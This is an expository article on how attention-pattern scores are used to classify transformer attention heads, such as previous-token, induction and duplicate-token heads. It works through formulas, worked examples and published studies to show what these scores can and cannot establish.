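# Attention-pattern scores for detecting types of attention head, and how far they can be trusted

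## What an attention head does and what a pattern score measures

An attention-pattern score is a number that summarises where an attention head, a component of a transformer language model, takes its information from. Transformers are the neural networks behind GPT, Claude and nearly all other current language models, and each contains from about a hundred to many thousands of heads. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, sort these heads into types such as "previous-token head" and "induction head". A score is usually the first evidence that a head belongs to a type. Researchers can compute it easily by running the model on suitable text, recording the head's attention weights and averaging the ones that matter for that type. It is less obvious what they can conclude from the average, and that depends on what an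 attention weight is.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 entries or more. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), each with a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward network. Each head and feed-forward network computes an output from the vectors and adds it to them. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total at each position, which is the original embedding plus the output of every earlier layer, the residual stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into logits, one number for each vocabulary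 entry. A higher logit means a higher probability that the entry comes next.

The feed-forward networks process each position separately, so only the attention heads can move information from one position to another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example, in which the text mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and stops a sentence later at a second "Aunt". Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", because a small set of attention heads carries the name forward from its first occurrence.

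### One head, step by step

The vector x_i is the residual stream at position i. A head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, and uses them as follows.

1. It computes a query vector q_i = W_Q x_i for the position that attends and a key vector k_j = W_K x_j for each position that it may attend to. The raw attention score of the pair is their dot product, s(i,j) = q_i · k_j / √d_k, where d_k is the length of the two vectors.
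2. The softmax function turns the raw scores of position i into weights: A(i,j) = exp s(i,j) / Σ_m exp s(i,m). The weights are positive and sum to one.
3. It computes a value vector v_j = W_V x_j for each position.
4. It adds to the residual stream at position i the weighted sum

output_i = Σ_j A(i,j) W_O v_j

Position i is the query position and position j is the key position. The attention pattern is the square table of all the A(i,j) on one input. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) gives the standard formula with the divisor √d_k. Elhage and colleagues omit the divisor, which is harmless because W_Q can absorb a constant.

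If the raw scores from "down" to the four tokens of "The cat sat down" are 1.39, 0, 2.64 and 0, their exponentials are about 4, 1, 14 and 1. These sum to 20, so the attention weights are 0.20, 0.05, 0.70 and 0.05. If the raw score for "The" rises to 2.64 and the others stay the same, the exponentials become 14, 1, 14 and 1, and the weight on "sat" drops from 0.70 to 0.47. A token's attention weight therefore depends on the other tokens' raw scores as well as its own. Kamath and colleagues, whose method breaks raw scores down into interpretable parts, name this as a limit of the method, because explaining why a head attended to one position may also require explaining why it did not attend to the others.

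The last step multiplies the weight on position j by v_j. If v_j is close to zero, even a weight of 0.70 adds almost nothing to the head's output. Heads put attention on such positions when no other position matches. A token that collects attention in this way, often the first in the text, is called an attention sink.

In textbook accounts, an attention layer joins its heads' results into one vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this matrix can be split into one block per head, which makes the layer's output a sum of separate head outputs. Because the outputs add, it makes sense to score, label or remove one head at a time.

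The kind of model determines which entries of the pattern can be nonzero. GPT-style models predict the next token, so they use causal attention, in which a mask sets A(i,j) to zero whenever j comes after i. The upper triangle of the pattern is therefore all zeros. The first token can attend only to itself, so A(1,1) equals one in every head on every text. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learns to fill in blanked-out words. Its attention is bidirectional, meaning every position can attend to every other, so a head can specialise in attending to the following token, which no head in a GPT-style model can do.

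### Where a head reads and what it writes

Put the definitions of q, k and v back into the formulas and the four matrices fall into two pairs:

s(i,j) = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j / √d_k

output_i = Σ_j A(i,j) (W_O W_V) x_j

The product W_Qᵀ W_K determines where the head attends, and Elhage and colleagues call the path through it the QK circuit. The product W_O W_V determines what the head writes when it attends, and they call that path the OV circuit. This separation follows from the algebra and holds for any head of this form. To illustrate it, they suggest running a model twice, recording all attention patterns on the first run and forcing the model to use them on the second. In an attention-only model, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because the attention weights, which normally depend on the tokens, are now fixed and only matrix multiplications and additions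 remain. They set aside layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors.

One-layer models make some errors because where a head attends is separate from what it writes. Suppose a head attends back to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and helps the model complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". What the head writes depends only on "keep", not on the token it attends from, so it must raise the logits of "mind" and "bay" in both places. This also favours the wrong phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found such errors frequently when they multiplied out the weights.

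Heads with the same pattern score can have opposite effects. If two heads in the same layer have identical weights, except that W_O in one is the negative of W_O in the other, their attention patterns agree on every input, and so does every score computed from those patterns. Yet if one head raises the probability of the token it attends to, the other lowers it by the same route.

The two circuits are independent within a head but mix across layers, because a later head computes its queries and keys from a residual stream to which earlier heads have already added. Induction heads depend on this mixing. An induction head at the second "Aunt" attends to "Sally" because "Sally" came after the first "Aunt", and a raw score computed from the two tokens alone could not reflect what preceded "Sally". In the two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, a previous-token head in the first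 layer copied each token's identity into the next position, and the induction head's keys included that information.

### The general form of a pattern score

To score a head one chooses a set of inputs D and a rule that selects, on each input x, a set P(x) of query-key pairs. The pattern score is the mean attention weight over those pairs:

score = (1/N) Σ_{x in D} Σ_{(i,j) in P(x)} A_x(i,j)

where A_x is the head's pattern on input x and N is the total number of pairs. The result lies between zero and one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define a previous-token score of exactly this kind: they draw a text from the training distribution, average all the entries A(i,i−1), and average the result over ten texts. Their prefix-matching score for induction heads changes only the inputs (random tokens, repeated) and the pairs.

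Here is a complete causal pattern for "The cat sat down". Its last row is the one computed above.

| Query ↓ / Key → | The | cat | sat | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| sat | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0 |
| down | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The previous-token score uses the pairs just below the diagonal, which have weights 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. "The" has no predecessor, so it supplies no pair. The score is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.70) / 3 = 0.80. A head that spread its attention evenly over the permitted positions would score (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 3, or about 0.36. That is well above zero because the text is so short.

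Other rules give different scores on the same table. Attention from each later token back to "The" averages (0.90 + 0.15 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.42. The 0.90 entry counts here as well because "The" is both the first token and the one just before "cat", and the pattern doesn't show which of these drew the attention. The diagonal, which measures attention from each token to itself, averages 0.30 over all four rows but 0.07 without the top one, entirely because the causal mask forces the top-left entry to be one. Such edge effects are smaller on texts of several hundred tokens, but on short diagnostic inputs they can change how a head is classified.

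Two further choices, how to weight the inputs and whether to summarise the entries by their mean, are easy to leave unreported. The formula above pools all pairs, so an input with many pairs counts for more than an input with few. If one input supplies a single pair of weight 0.9 and another supplies nine pairs of weight 0.1, the pooled score is 0.18, but averaging within each input first gives 0.50. A mean of 0.50 may come from a head that puts half its attention on the target every time, or from one that puts all of it there half the time and none the rest of the time. Telling these heads apart requires looking at the individual entries.

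### Three claims that people rest on a score

Suppose a head gets a high prefix-matching score and a paper then calls it an induction head. The name may stand for any of these claims:

1. The attention claim: on inputs of this kind, the head attends from a repeated token to the token that followed it before.
2. The function claim: the head performs induction, which is to say that it finds the earlier continuation and makes the model more likely to repeat it.
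3. The dependence claim: the model relies on this head when it repeats sequences, or learns from context more generally.

The score is direct evidence for the claim about where a head attends, so the remaining questions about that claim are how many inputs were tested and of what kind. Elhage and colleagues first inspected their induction heads on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, and noted that a single, well-known passage could not give much confidence about the heads' general behaviour. They then tested sequences of random tokens repeated three times, which lack the ordinary statistics of language, and found the same attention pattern.

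Testing a claim about a head's function also requires examining the OV circuit, because an induction head is defined partly by its output. Olsson and colleagues therefore pair the prefix-matching score with a copying score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the head's output favours the token it attends to over other tokens. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they report one head with a prefix-matching score of 0.75 and a copying score of 0.89, and another with scores of 0.85 and 0.20. The second head looks like the better induction head on attention alone. It turned out to help with translation between English, French and German, and they guess that later layers process its output further before it affects the prediction.

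A head's own output is not always enough to determine its function either. The previous-token head in the two-layer models has a clear pattern, but that pattern alone doesn't show that the head is mainly used to supply keys to the induction heads in the second layer. A claim about a head's function also needs to state which inputs it covers. Kamath and colleagues label heads by their role on the prompt under study, and say they do not generally expect a head to have only that role on a broader range of text.

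Testing whether a model depends on a head requires an intervention. Ablating a head means running the model with that head's output removed, or replaced by an average or by its output on another input. If the ablated model's predictions are worse than the intact model's on some task, this shows that the model was relying on the head for that task.

Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads account for most in-context learning, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets more text to go on, and they rate their evidence as stronger where it includes ablations. They had prefix-matching scores for models of all sizes but ablations only for the small ones. They call the evidence strong and causal for small models with attention layers only, and medium and correlational for large models. Much of the dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions is about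 the same inference, from what a model attends to, to what its predictions depend on. An ablation that changes little is harder to interpret, because other heads may compensate. Kamath and colleagues suspected this was happening when they had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads to stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from completing "Aunt" with "Sally". When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

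The dependence claim is the hardest to test, but establishing it does not establish the function claim. In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) ablated five heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The log-probability of the correct answer to clock-time arithmetic problems fell by 1.875 nats (the natural-logarithm unit), against at most 0.486 on any other family of prompts, so the model needed those heads. Quirke then tested whether the most important head carries the instruction to add or subtract, by copying its activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209 nats, but an activation from a control prompt that called for the same computation as the target prompt raised it by 1.338. The test therefore gave no sign that the head carried addition in particular.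 Quirke adds that this does not prove the absence of such a signal, since no experiment had shown that the method would detect one in a prompt with an explicit competing instruction.

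## Scoring induction heads on repeated random tokens

Researchers look for induction heads by giving a model the same sequence of random tokens twice. For each token in the second copy, they measure how strongly each head attends from that token to the one that followed it in the first copy. A head's average across these tokens is its prefix-matching score, also called the induction score. The text needs no annotation because the repetition determines in advance which position an induction head should attend to.

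### The procedure

1. Draw N random tokens from the model's vocabulary.
2. Write the sequence out twice, giving 2N tokens, with a start-of-text token in front if the model normally receives one.
3. Run the model and record every head's attention pattern.
4. For each position i in the second copy, read the entry A(i, i−N+1), and average these entries for each head.
5. Do the same with several fresh sequences and average the results.

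The token at position i in the second copy first appeared N places earlier, at i−N, so the token that followed it is at i−N+1. A start-of-text token moves both positions by one and leaves the distance between them unchanged. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, write the score of one head on one prompt as

score = (1/(N−1)) Σ_{i=N+1}^{2N−1} A(i, i−N+1)

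For example, with N = 4, the prompt could be "lamp seven coil rust lamp seven coil rust". The table shows the second half of an invented attention pattern, with the entries used in the score in bold.

| Query ↓ / Key → | 1 lamp | 2 seven | 3 coil | 4 rust | 5 lamp | 6 seven | 7 coil | 8 rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 lamp | 0.10 | **0.70** | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 seven | 0.10 | 0.02 | **0.80** | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
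| 7 coil | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.60** | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 8 rust | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The score is (0.70 + 0.80 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.70. The sum leaves out the last row because the first "rust" ended the first copy, so the token after it belongs to the second copy. An induction head should attend to that token too, and this one does with a weight of 0.50. Including that weight would lower the score to 0.65, but on long sequences it makes almost no difference. An off-by-one error is more serious. Reading A(i, i−N), the diagonal for duplicate-token heads, in the same three rows would give 0.06.

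The published definition can lead to a similar error. Olsson and colleagues describe attention to earlier tokens that "were followed by" the current token. Taken literally, that means the position before the match, so the second "seven" would attend to "lamp" instead of "coil". They add that the head attends to the token that induction would suggest comes next, which makes it clear that they mean "coil". *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool for inspecting attention heads, describes the same score unambiguously as attention from the second A to the first B in a sequence A B … A.

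### Why the tokens are random

On ordinary text, a head can attend to the expected position without doing induction. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the second "cat" may attend to "sat" because the head matched the first "cat", or only because "sat" is a plausible word to follow "cat". Olsson and colleagues use random sequences to rule out heads that merely copy earlier tokens that would fit well in the next position. In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, Ji-An, Zhou and colleagues (2024) similarly explain that random tokens remove the influence of normal token statistics.

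Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) show how large that influence can be in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*. They trained billion-parameter models under a regime called Hapax, which removes the incentive to copy by excluding from the training loss every token that completes a token pair already seen in the context. They tested the models by showing them a 25-token sequence, repeating all but the last token, and checking whether they predicted the last one. On random tokens, the Hapax model's accuracy was 66 per cent below that of an ordinary model. On Wikipedia passages, its accuracy at first rose during training, and it rose equally when the passage appeared only once. The model was predicting those tokens from its knowledge of English, so success on repeated natural text would have been poor evidence of induction.

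The disadvantage of random tokens is that models almost never process such text in use. The essay *Some common confusion about induction heads* argues that behaviour on random tokens reveals little about a head in general. Some heads may process natural text in complicated ways and fall back on induction when a prompt contains nothing else they can use. The essay cites heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small (9.6 and 9.9), which rank in the top tenth on both prefix matching and copying. Other researchers call these heads "name movers" because they supply the missing name in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to".

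In a comment under the essay, its author reports that some heads in GPT-2 small are sensitive to distant context but have low induction scores. The author tested sensitivity by replacing the distant context in a single head's input with unrelated text and measuring how much the model's predictions worsened. The author did not know what these heads were doing; they may perform a form of induction that appears only on natural text, or something else altogether.

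### The two-part definition and its evaluators

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties on repeated random tokens, prefix matching and copying. Both properties vary continuously, but the paper reports a clear subset of heads that show them far more strongly than expected by chance.

Each prompt for the prefix-matching score is a start-of-sequence token followed by a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times. The random tokens exclude the most and least common ones, and the score is averaged over ten such prompts. Without the start token, some heads that match prefixes on real text get abnormally low scores.

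They compute the copying score on 25 random tokens without repetition, in these steps:

1. Take the head's contribution to the residual stream and multiply it by the unembedding matrix, which gives the head's direct effect on every logit.
2. Subtract the mean effect and set negative values to zero, so that only increases count.
3. Compute the ratio r of the increase for the attended token to the increase for all tokens in the sample. By their construction r runs from 0 to 0.5.
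4. Rescale r to run from −1 to 1.

If the rescaling is linear, the score is 4r − 1, and the translation head described earlier, which scored 0.20, has r = 0.30. They omitted the start token from this test by mistake and say that including it would have been better.

Some later work drops the copying criterion and identifies induction heads by prefix matching alone. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, argue that this is enough because less relevant heads also tend to copy. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) takes the same position, citing a study in which Bansal and colleagues removed heads in ascending order of copying score. The model's total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the first heads removed. Copying therefore seems to be spread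 across nearly all heads, so a high copying score does little to distinguish an induction head. This is a reason not to rely on copying scores alone, but it doesn't show that every head with a high prefix-matching score copies. The translation head, for example, has a high prefix-matching score but doesn't copy.

In both small and large models, Olsson and colleagues found that heads with a positive prefix-matching score were more likely to have a positive copying score, and the correlation was stronger among the heads that scored highest on prefix matching. The distribution was sharper in small models, so large models have more heads whose label is debatable. Induction heads form in the last layer of small attention-only models, but in models with 24 and 40 layers most of them form in the first half.

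### Checking the scores against the weights

In small attention-only models the weights themselves offer a way to test whether the scores measure what they should. To check copying, Olsson and colleagues use the eigenvalues λ of the head's OV matrix, which maps the attended token to its effect on the logits. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination, as copying requires. The summary measure is

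Σλ / Σ|λ|

which is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. The copying score correlated well with it.

The corresponding check on prefix matching has to include earlier heads, because an induction head matches its query against what came before the key position. For each earlier head k they compute p_k, its previous-token score on an example text. They then combine the weights of the head under test with those of the earlier heads:

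M = Σ_k p_k W_Eᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) (W_O^k W_V^k) W_E

Here W_E is the embedding matrix, W_Q and W_K belong to the head being tested, and W_O^k and W_V^k belong to head k. The entry of M for tokens a and b is the contribution to the raw attention score when the query token is a and the token before the key position is b. On the diagonal, a and b are the same token, so a large positive trace (the sum of the diagonal, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues) means that the head favours positions preceded by a copy of the current token. The trace also correlated well with the score in the small models.

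This is good evidence that the scores track the intended circuits in those models. The test is not fully independent, since the p_k come from attention patterns, and it covers only one way a head could match prefixes. A head might instead match several preceding tokens or use positional information. *Some common confusion about induction heads* warns against assuming that large models use the mechanism found in two-layer models. In large models, a high score establishes the behaviour but not how the model produces it.

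Even in two-layer models, exact matching accounts for only part of what an induction head does. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis describes a replication at Redwood Research in which his group replaced an induction head's attention with an idealised version that attends only to the first token and to exact matches. This recovered about 65 per cent of the loss difference between the intact model and one with the head removed. Allowing matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10 per cent. The same kind of substitution for a previous-token head recovered 99 per cent.

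### Choices that change the score

The target is always N−1 positions before the query, so N determines how far back the head must attend. With N = 2 the target is the previous token, so a perfect previous-token head would get a perfect induction score. In Olsson and colleagues' setup, the target in the nearest copy is 24 positions back, and in Bajaj and colleagues', where N = 1,000, it is 999 positions back. When N is large, a high score is unlikely to come from a head that always attends a fixed distance back, and varying N between prompts would test for this directly. A larger N also lowers the score of a head that spreads its attention evenly, from 0.17 in the worked example to less than 0.001 at N = 1,000.

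Distance may also affect the score because induction heads can favor recent tokens. *'Recency bias' in an induction head*, a blog post about a two-layer attention-only model, tests prompts in which a token A is followed first by B, later by C, and then appears again at the end. When both earlier pairs were far from the end, the model gave B and C about the same probability. When the second A was within four tokens of the end, C became clearly more likely, and the induction head attended more strongly to it. The bias persisted without positional embeddings. The post's tentative explanation is that most first-layer heads average over more tokens at later positions, which makes their outputs smaller there. This result comes from one small model, but it is a reason to report N along with the score.

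Averaging the attention weights is a problem only with more than two copies. With four, a token has one earlier successor to attend to in the second copy, two in the third and three in the fourth, but its attention in each copy can't total more than one. An ideal head, which puts all its attention on these successors, therefore spreads three units of attention over six entries, for a mean of 0.5. Yet Olsson and colleagues report a score of 0.94 with four copies, and Crosbie and Shutova, also with four, report scores up to 0.98. They must have summed the weights on all the earlier successors in each row of the attention matrix before averaging, or counted only some of the successors. A sensible rule is that an ideal head should score 1, as it does on the version that Ji-An and colleagues define.

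Studies also need to specify how they choose random tokens. Crosbie and Shutova exclude the most and least common 4 per cent. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) shuffle the tokens of a real document to avoid tokens so rare in training that the model never learned to handle them properly. But a shuffled document can contain the same word many times, and a different token may follow each occurrence. Uniform sampling has the same problem on a smaller scale. Drawing 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 will produce about ten matching pairs by chance, while drawing 25 will almost never produce one. Near-duplicates are harder to avoid. In the ordinary model that Şahin and colleagues trained, the embeddings of "National" with and without a leading space had a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means the same direction. Bajaj and colleagues used only common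 words and do not know whether other tokens would change their results.

Published scores for similar models can differ by more than any of these choices seems able to explain. Crosbie and Shutova found that about 3 per cent of the heads in Meta's Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or higher. Even if every other head scored just under 0.3, the mean over all heads could not exceed about 0.32. For the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, Bajaj and colleagues report a mean of 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Under their formula, a typical head would put a third of its attention on one position out of more than a thousand. Their ranking of heads was still informative, since removing the top-scoring heads generally damaged list recall more than removing random ones. But absolute scores from different papers should not be compared until someone has run the same code on both models.

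### Natural text instead of random tokens

Induction heads can also be scored on natural text, which contains plenty of literal repetition. In the training data that Şahin and colleagues used, 31.7 per cent of tokens completed a token pair that had already occurred in the same context. Luger and colleagues compute their induction score on such repeats in a standard dataset, averaging over the query-key pairs where literal copying would apply. This measures what a head does on text similar to what the model processes in use, but it lets ordinary language statistics affect the score, which repeated random tokens are meant to prevent.

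Repeating a natural passage in full tests heads on meaningful text while keeping the target positions known, as they are with random tokens. Tom Lieberum, in another comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, ran public models on two consecutive copies of the opening paragraph of Harry Potter to look for induction heads. In head 20 of layer 21 in GPT2-XL, nearly every token in the second copy attended to the token that had followed it in the first. A researcher who runs both this test and the random-token test can see whether a head's behaviour depends on the text making sense.

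### Fuzzy induction

Both versions of the score count only matches between identical tokens. Luger and colleagues found induction heads throughout Claude 3.5 Haiku. They observed that heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. They call this looser matching fuzzy induction and note that their induction score does not measure it.

The paper's main example is a head that matches rhymes. On a passage of verse, the head attended most strongly from the word "gleam", which had not appeared before, to the line break after "dream". The paper breaks the raw attention score down into products of features, which are directions in the model's activations that correspond to interpretable properties. Each product pairs a feature at the query position with one at the key position. In a literal induction head, the largest products would pair "the current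 token is X" with "this token comes after X". Here, a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line was paired with one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head's output was ordinary copying, since it read a line break and promoted a line break. The fuzzy matching was entirely in the QK circuit, so a copying score would not reveal it. The same paper reports heads that match words across languages, opposites, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", and items in the same place in two lists.

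A fuzzy head may still score well on repeated random tokens, because a token also matches itself in sound and meaning. The rhyming head also did standard induction elsewhere in the passage, on the "'m" of a repeated "I'm". Olsson and colleagues describe a head with a prefix-matching score of 0.94 that performs a more abstract task. They gave it lines built from four templates, such as a month followed by an animal, each ending in a colon and a number identifying its template. From the colon after "January bird", the head attended mainly to the line with "April fish", which follows the same template, rather than the one with "grey bird", which shares a word. Across a range of such prompts, it put about 65 per cent of its attention on the correct positions. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a head's matching is literal or abstract, and a head that matches abstractly may score low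 if it needs grammar or list structure that random tokens lack.

### Concept induction heads

Feucht and colleagues identify "concept induction heads", for which the usual target position is wrong. When a model is about to copy a word made of several tokens, a literal induction head attends to the word's first token. A concept induction head attends to the last token, where earlier work suggests that models store the meaning of the whole word. This would help with translation, where a word and its equivalent often have different numbers of tokens.

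They find these heads by their effect on the output. Take "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". A clean prompt contains random tokens followed by "waxwing", then a line break, then the same random tokens followed by "w". A corrupted prompt has the same second half but an unrelated first half, so it offers nothing to copy. They take one head's output from the clean prompt at the last random token before the final "w", insert it at the same place in the corrupted prompt, and measure the rise in the probability of "ax". Over a set C of 1,024 names and other multi-token expressions, where c₂ is the second token of expression c, the concept-copying score is

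(1/|C|) Σ_{c in C} [P(c₂ after insertion) − P(c₂ in the corrupted prompt)]

The head acts one position before "w", so a head that raises the probability of "ax" from there must be carrying information about more than the next token. A token-copying score replaces the word with random tokens and measures the rise in the probability of the first one. A control measured the same rise for the second random token. In all four models tested (Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b), the largest effect in this control was at least three times smaller than for real expressions, so the heads seem to copy meaningful units rather than just any run of tokens.

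Two attention scores accompany these causal ones. The next-token matching score is the prefix-matching score taken at a single query position per prompt, the last random token before the item to copy. The last-token matching score uses the same query position but measures attention to the end of the multi-token word. Both adjust the attention weights for the size of the value vectors. In Llama-2-7b, next-token matching correlated with token copying at r = 0.63, and last-token matching with concept copying at r = 0.44. These correlations explain about 40 and 19 per cent of the variance, so attention to the expected position is informative but leaves most of the variation in heads' effects unexplained. Last-token scores also tend to be lower, partly because attention can spread over the word. For example, the model may already predict "windowpane" after "window" and "p".

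The rankings by token-copying and concept-copying score shared few top heads, and the two scores did not correlate. A few heads did some of both kinds of copying. Head 11.2 of Llama-2-7b, for example, ranked third for token copying but also attended considerably to the ends of words.

In Llama-2-7b, removing the top concept heads reduced accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but left literal copying intact. Removing token heads stopped the model from copying nonsense, but it could still translate. With 32 token heads removed, it paraphrased a sentence instead of repeating it word for word. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9b. Feucht and colleagues also moved the outputs of 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. The model then tended to produce the word from the first prompt, but in Chinese, which suggests that these heads carry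 meaning that is largely independent of language.

A model can also learn from context when its prefix-matching scores are low throughout. The Hapax models of Şahin and colleagues developed fewer and weaker induction heads. On tasks that don't require copying the answer from the prompt, such as naming a country's capital after five examples, the main Hapax model beat the ordinary one in 13 of 21 statistically significant comparisons. It did much worse on some tasks, including sentiment classification, where its accuracy was 15.8 per cent against the ordinary model's 64.1. Tasks like sentiment classification have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples and a model can copy it. When the researchers removed examples containing the right answer, the Hapax model did better in 20 of 21 significant comparisons.

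## Scoring previous-token, positional and duplicate-token heads

The prefix-matching score averages the attention weights along one diagonal of the attention pattern. Other diagonals give the scores for heads that attend to the previous token, to their own position, to a token some fixed distance back, or to an earlier copy of the current token. On a text of n tokens, the score for a distance of k positions is

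score(k) = (1/(n−k)) Σ_{i=k+1}^{n} A(i, i−k)

With k = 1 this is the previous-token score, and with k = 0 it is the self-attention or identity score. If the text is a sequence of N random tokens written twice, k = N gives the duplicate-token score, and k = N−1 gives the prefix-matching score plus two entries at the ends of the diagonal, which hardly matter when N is large. Computing the score for every k takes no extra runs of the model, and a peak at an unexpected k reveals a positional head.

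In bidirectional models, k can also be negative. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examines small masked diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides. In every training run, the first layer had one dominant head that attended from the mask to the token on its left and another that attended to the token on its right. In the run the paper shows in detail, removing either head reduced the model's induction far more than removing any other head in that layer. Computing only the previous-token score would have missed the head that attended to the right.

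### Local windows

Some heads spread their attention over several recent tokens, so they get a modest score at each distance. A window score adds up the weights on all positions in a chosen range. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) computes both a five-token window score and a previous-token score for the 192 heads of a small model. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) instead averages the weights on the four positions from two to five tokens back, which excludes the current and previous tokens. A head with all its attention in that range would score 1 as a sum but 0.25 as a mean, so papers need to specify which one they use.

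Window scores also have a higher baseline than previous-token scores. The passages in *Through the Bottleneck* are 64 tokens long. If the window consists of the current token and the four before it, a head that spread its attention evenly over all permitted positions would have a window score of about 0.27 and a previous-token score of about 0.06.

### Choosing the text

Previous-token and self-attention scores can be computed on any text, because the target position is always known. *Through the Bottleneck* uses 50 passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. On such text, a head can attend to the previous token because of what that token is rather than its position. For example, a head that attends from nouns to their adjectives will get part of its previous-token score from phrases like "red car". Random tokens remove most of these relations, but a test on them will also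 miss any head that attends one position back only where two tokens form a single word.

Even a head with an established previous-token label may respond to content. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) breaks a model's weights into components and examines one such head as it attends from "went" to "John". Components associated with names contributed strongly to that attention, and ablating them together with some more general components suppressed it. This result covers only one pair of words in one sentence, and previous-token heads look simpler when averaged over a whole corpus. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their behaviour departs from that of a head whose attention depends only on token types and their co-occurrence. Previous-token and duplicate-token heads came near the bottom,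 while three induction heads were among the top twenty. Scoring a head on both random and natural text takes little compute, and a large gap between the two scores suggests that content matters.

### Duplicate-token heads and the neighbouring diagonal

A duplicate-token head attends from a token to an earlier occurrence of the same token, so testing for one requires input with repeated tokens. Repeated random tokens work for both this score and prefix matching. The table shows the position to which each score measures attention, for tokens in the second half of "lamp seven coil rust lamp seven coil rust", where N = 4.

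| Query | Self (i) | Previous token (i−1) | Duplicate token (i−4) | Induction (i−3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 lamp | 5 lamp | 4 rust | 1 lamp | 2 seven |
| 6 seven | 6 seven | 5 lamp | 2 seven | 3 coil |
| 7 coil | 7 coil | 6 seven | 3 coil | 4 rust |
| 8 rust | 8 rust | 7 coil | 4 rust | 5 lamp |

In every row, the duplicate-token and induction targets are next to each other. On a plot of the attention pattern, the two kinds of head appear as stripes parallel to the main diagonal, one position apart, which is too close to tell apart by eye on a sequence of 100 tokens. The off-by-one error described earlier can occur when the code counts a start-of-text token as part of N, because the induction formula then gives the duplicate-token target.

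As with prefix matching, a head that always attends a fixed distance back could get a high score without comparing any tokens. *Weights Read and Write Features* uses a random permutation in its duplicate-token probe. If the second copy contains the same tokens in shuffled order, the distance back to the earlier occurrence varies from token to token. The score is then the average of A(i, p(i)), where p(i) is the position of the earlier occurrence of the token at i. Shuffling also removes the repeated order that induction relies on.

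Xu uses sequences with a single repeat, made of filler, a random pair A B, more filler and then a second A. For attention from the last token, the first A is the duplicate-token target and B is the induction target. Each sequence supplies only one query position, and Xu runs 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens each.

### An induction score that measures duplicates

Even published labels can confuse the two targets. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied copying in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their prompts have the form A B C D … A B C, and the correct next token is D. For each head, they averaged the attention from the second C over many prompts. Their "induction score" is the weight on the first C, so it measures duplicate-token attention. They acknowledge this in an appendix and separately measure the attention to D, the induction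 target.

When Makou and colleagues replaced the attention to C with the attention to D in their classification, 86.9 per cent of the 1,088 heads in the five models kept the same label. About 143 heads changed label, more than the 100 that show the standard induction pattern. Agreement is high partly because most heads are neither induction nor duplicate-token heads and would keep their label whichever position the score used. Even a rule that never labelled a head as an induction head would agree with the standard criterion for induction heads in 988 cases, or 90.8 per cent.

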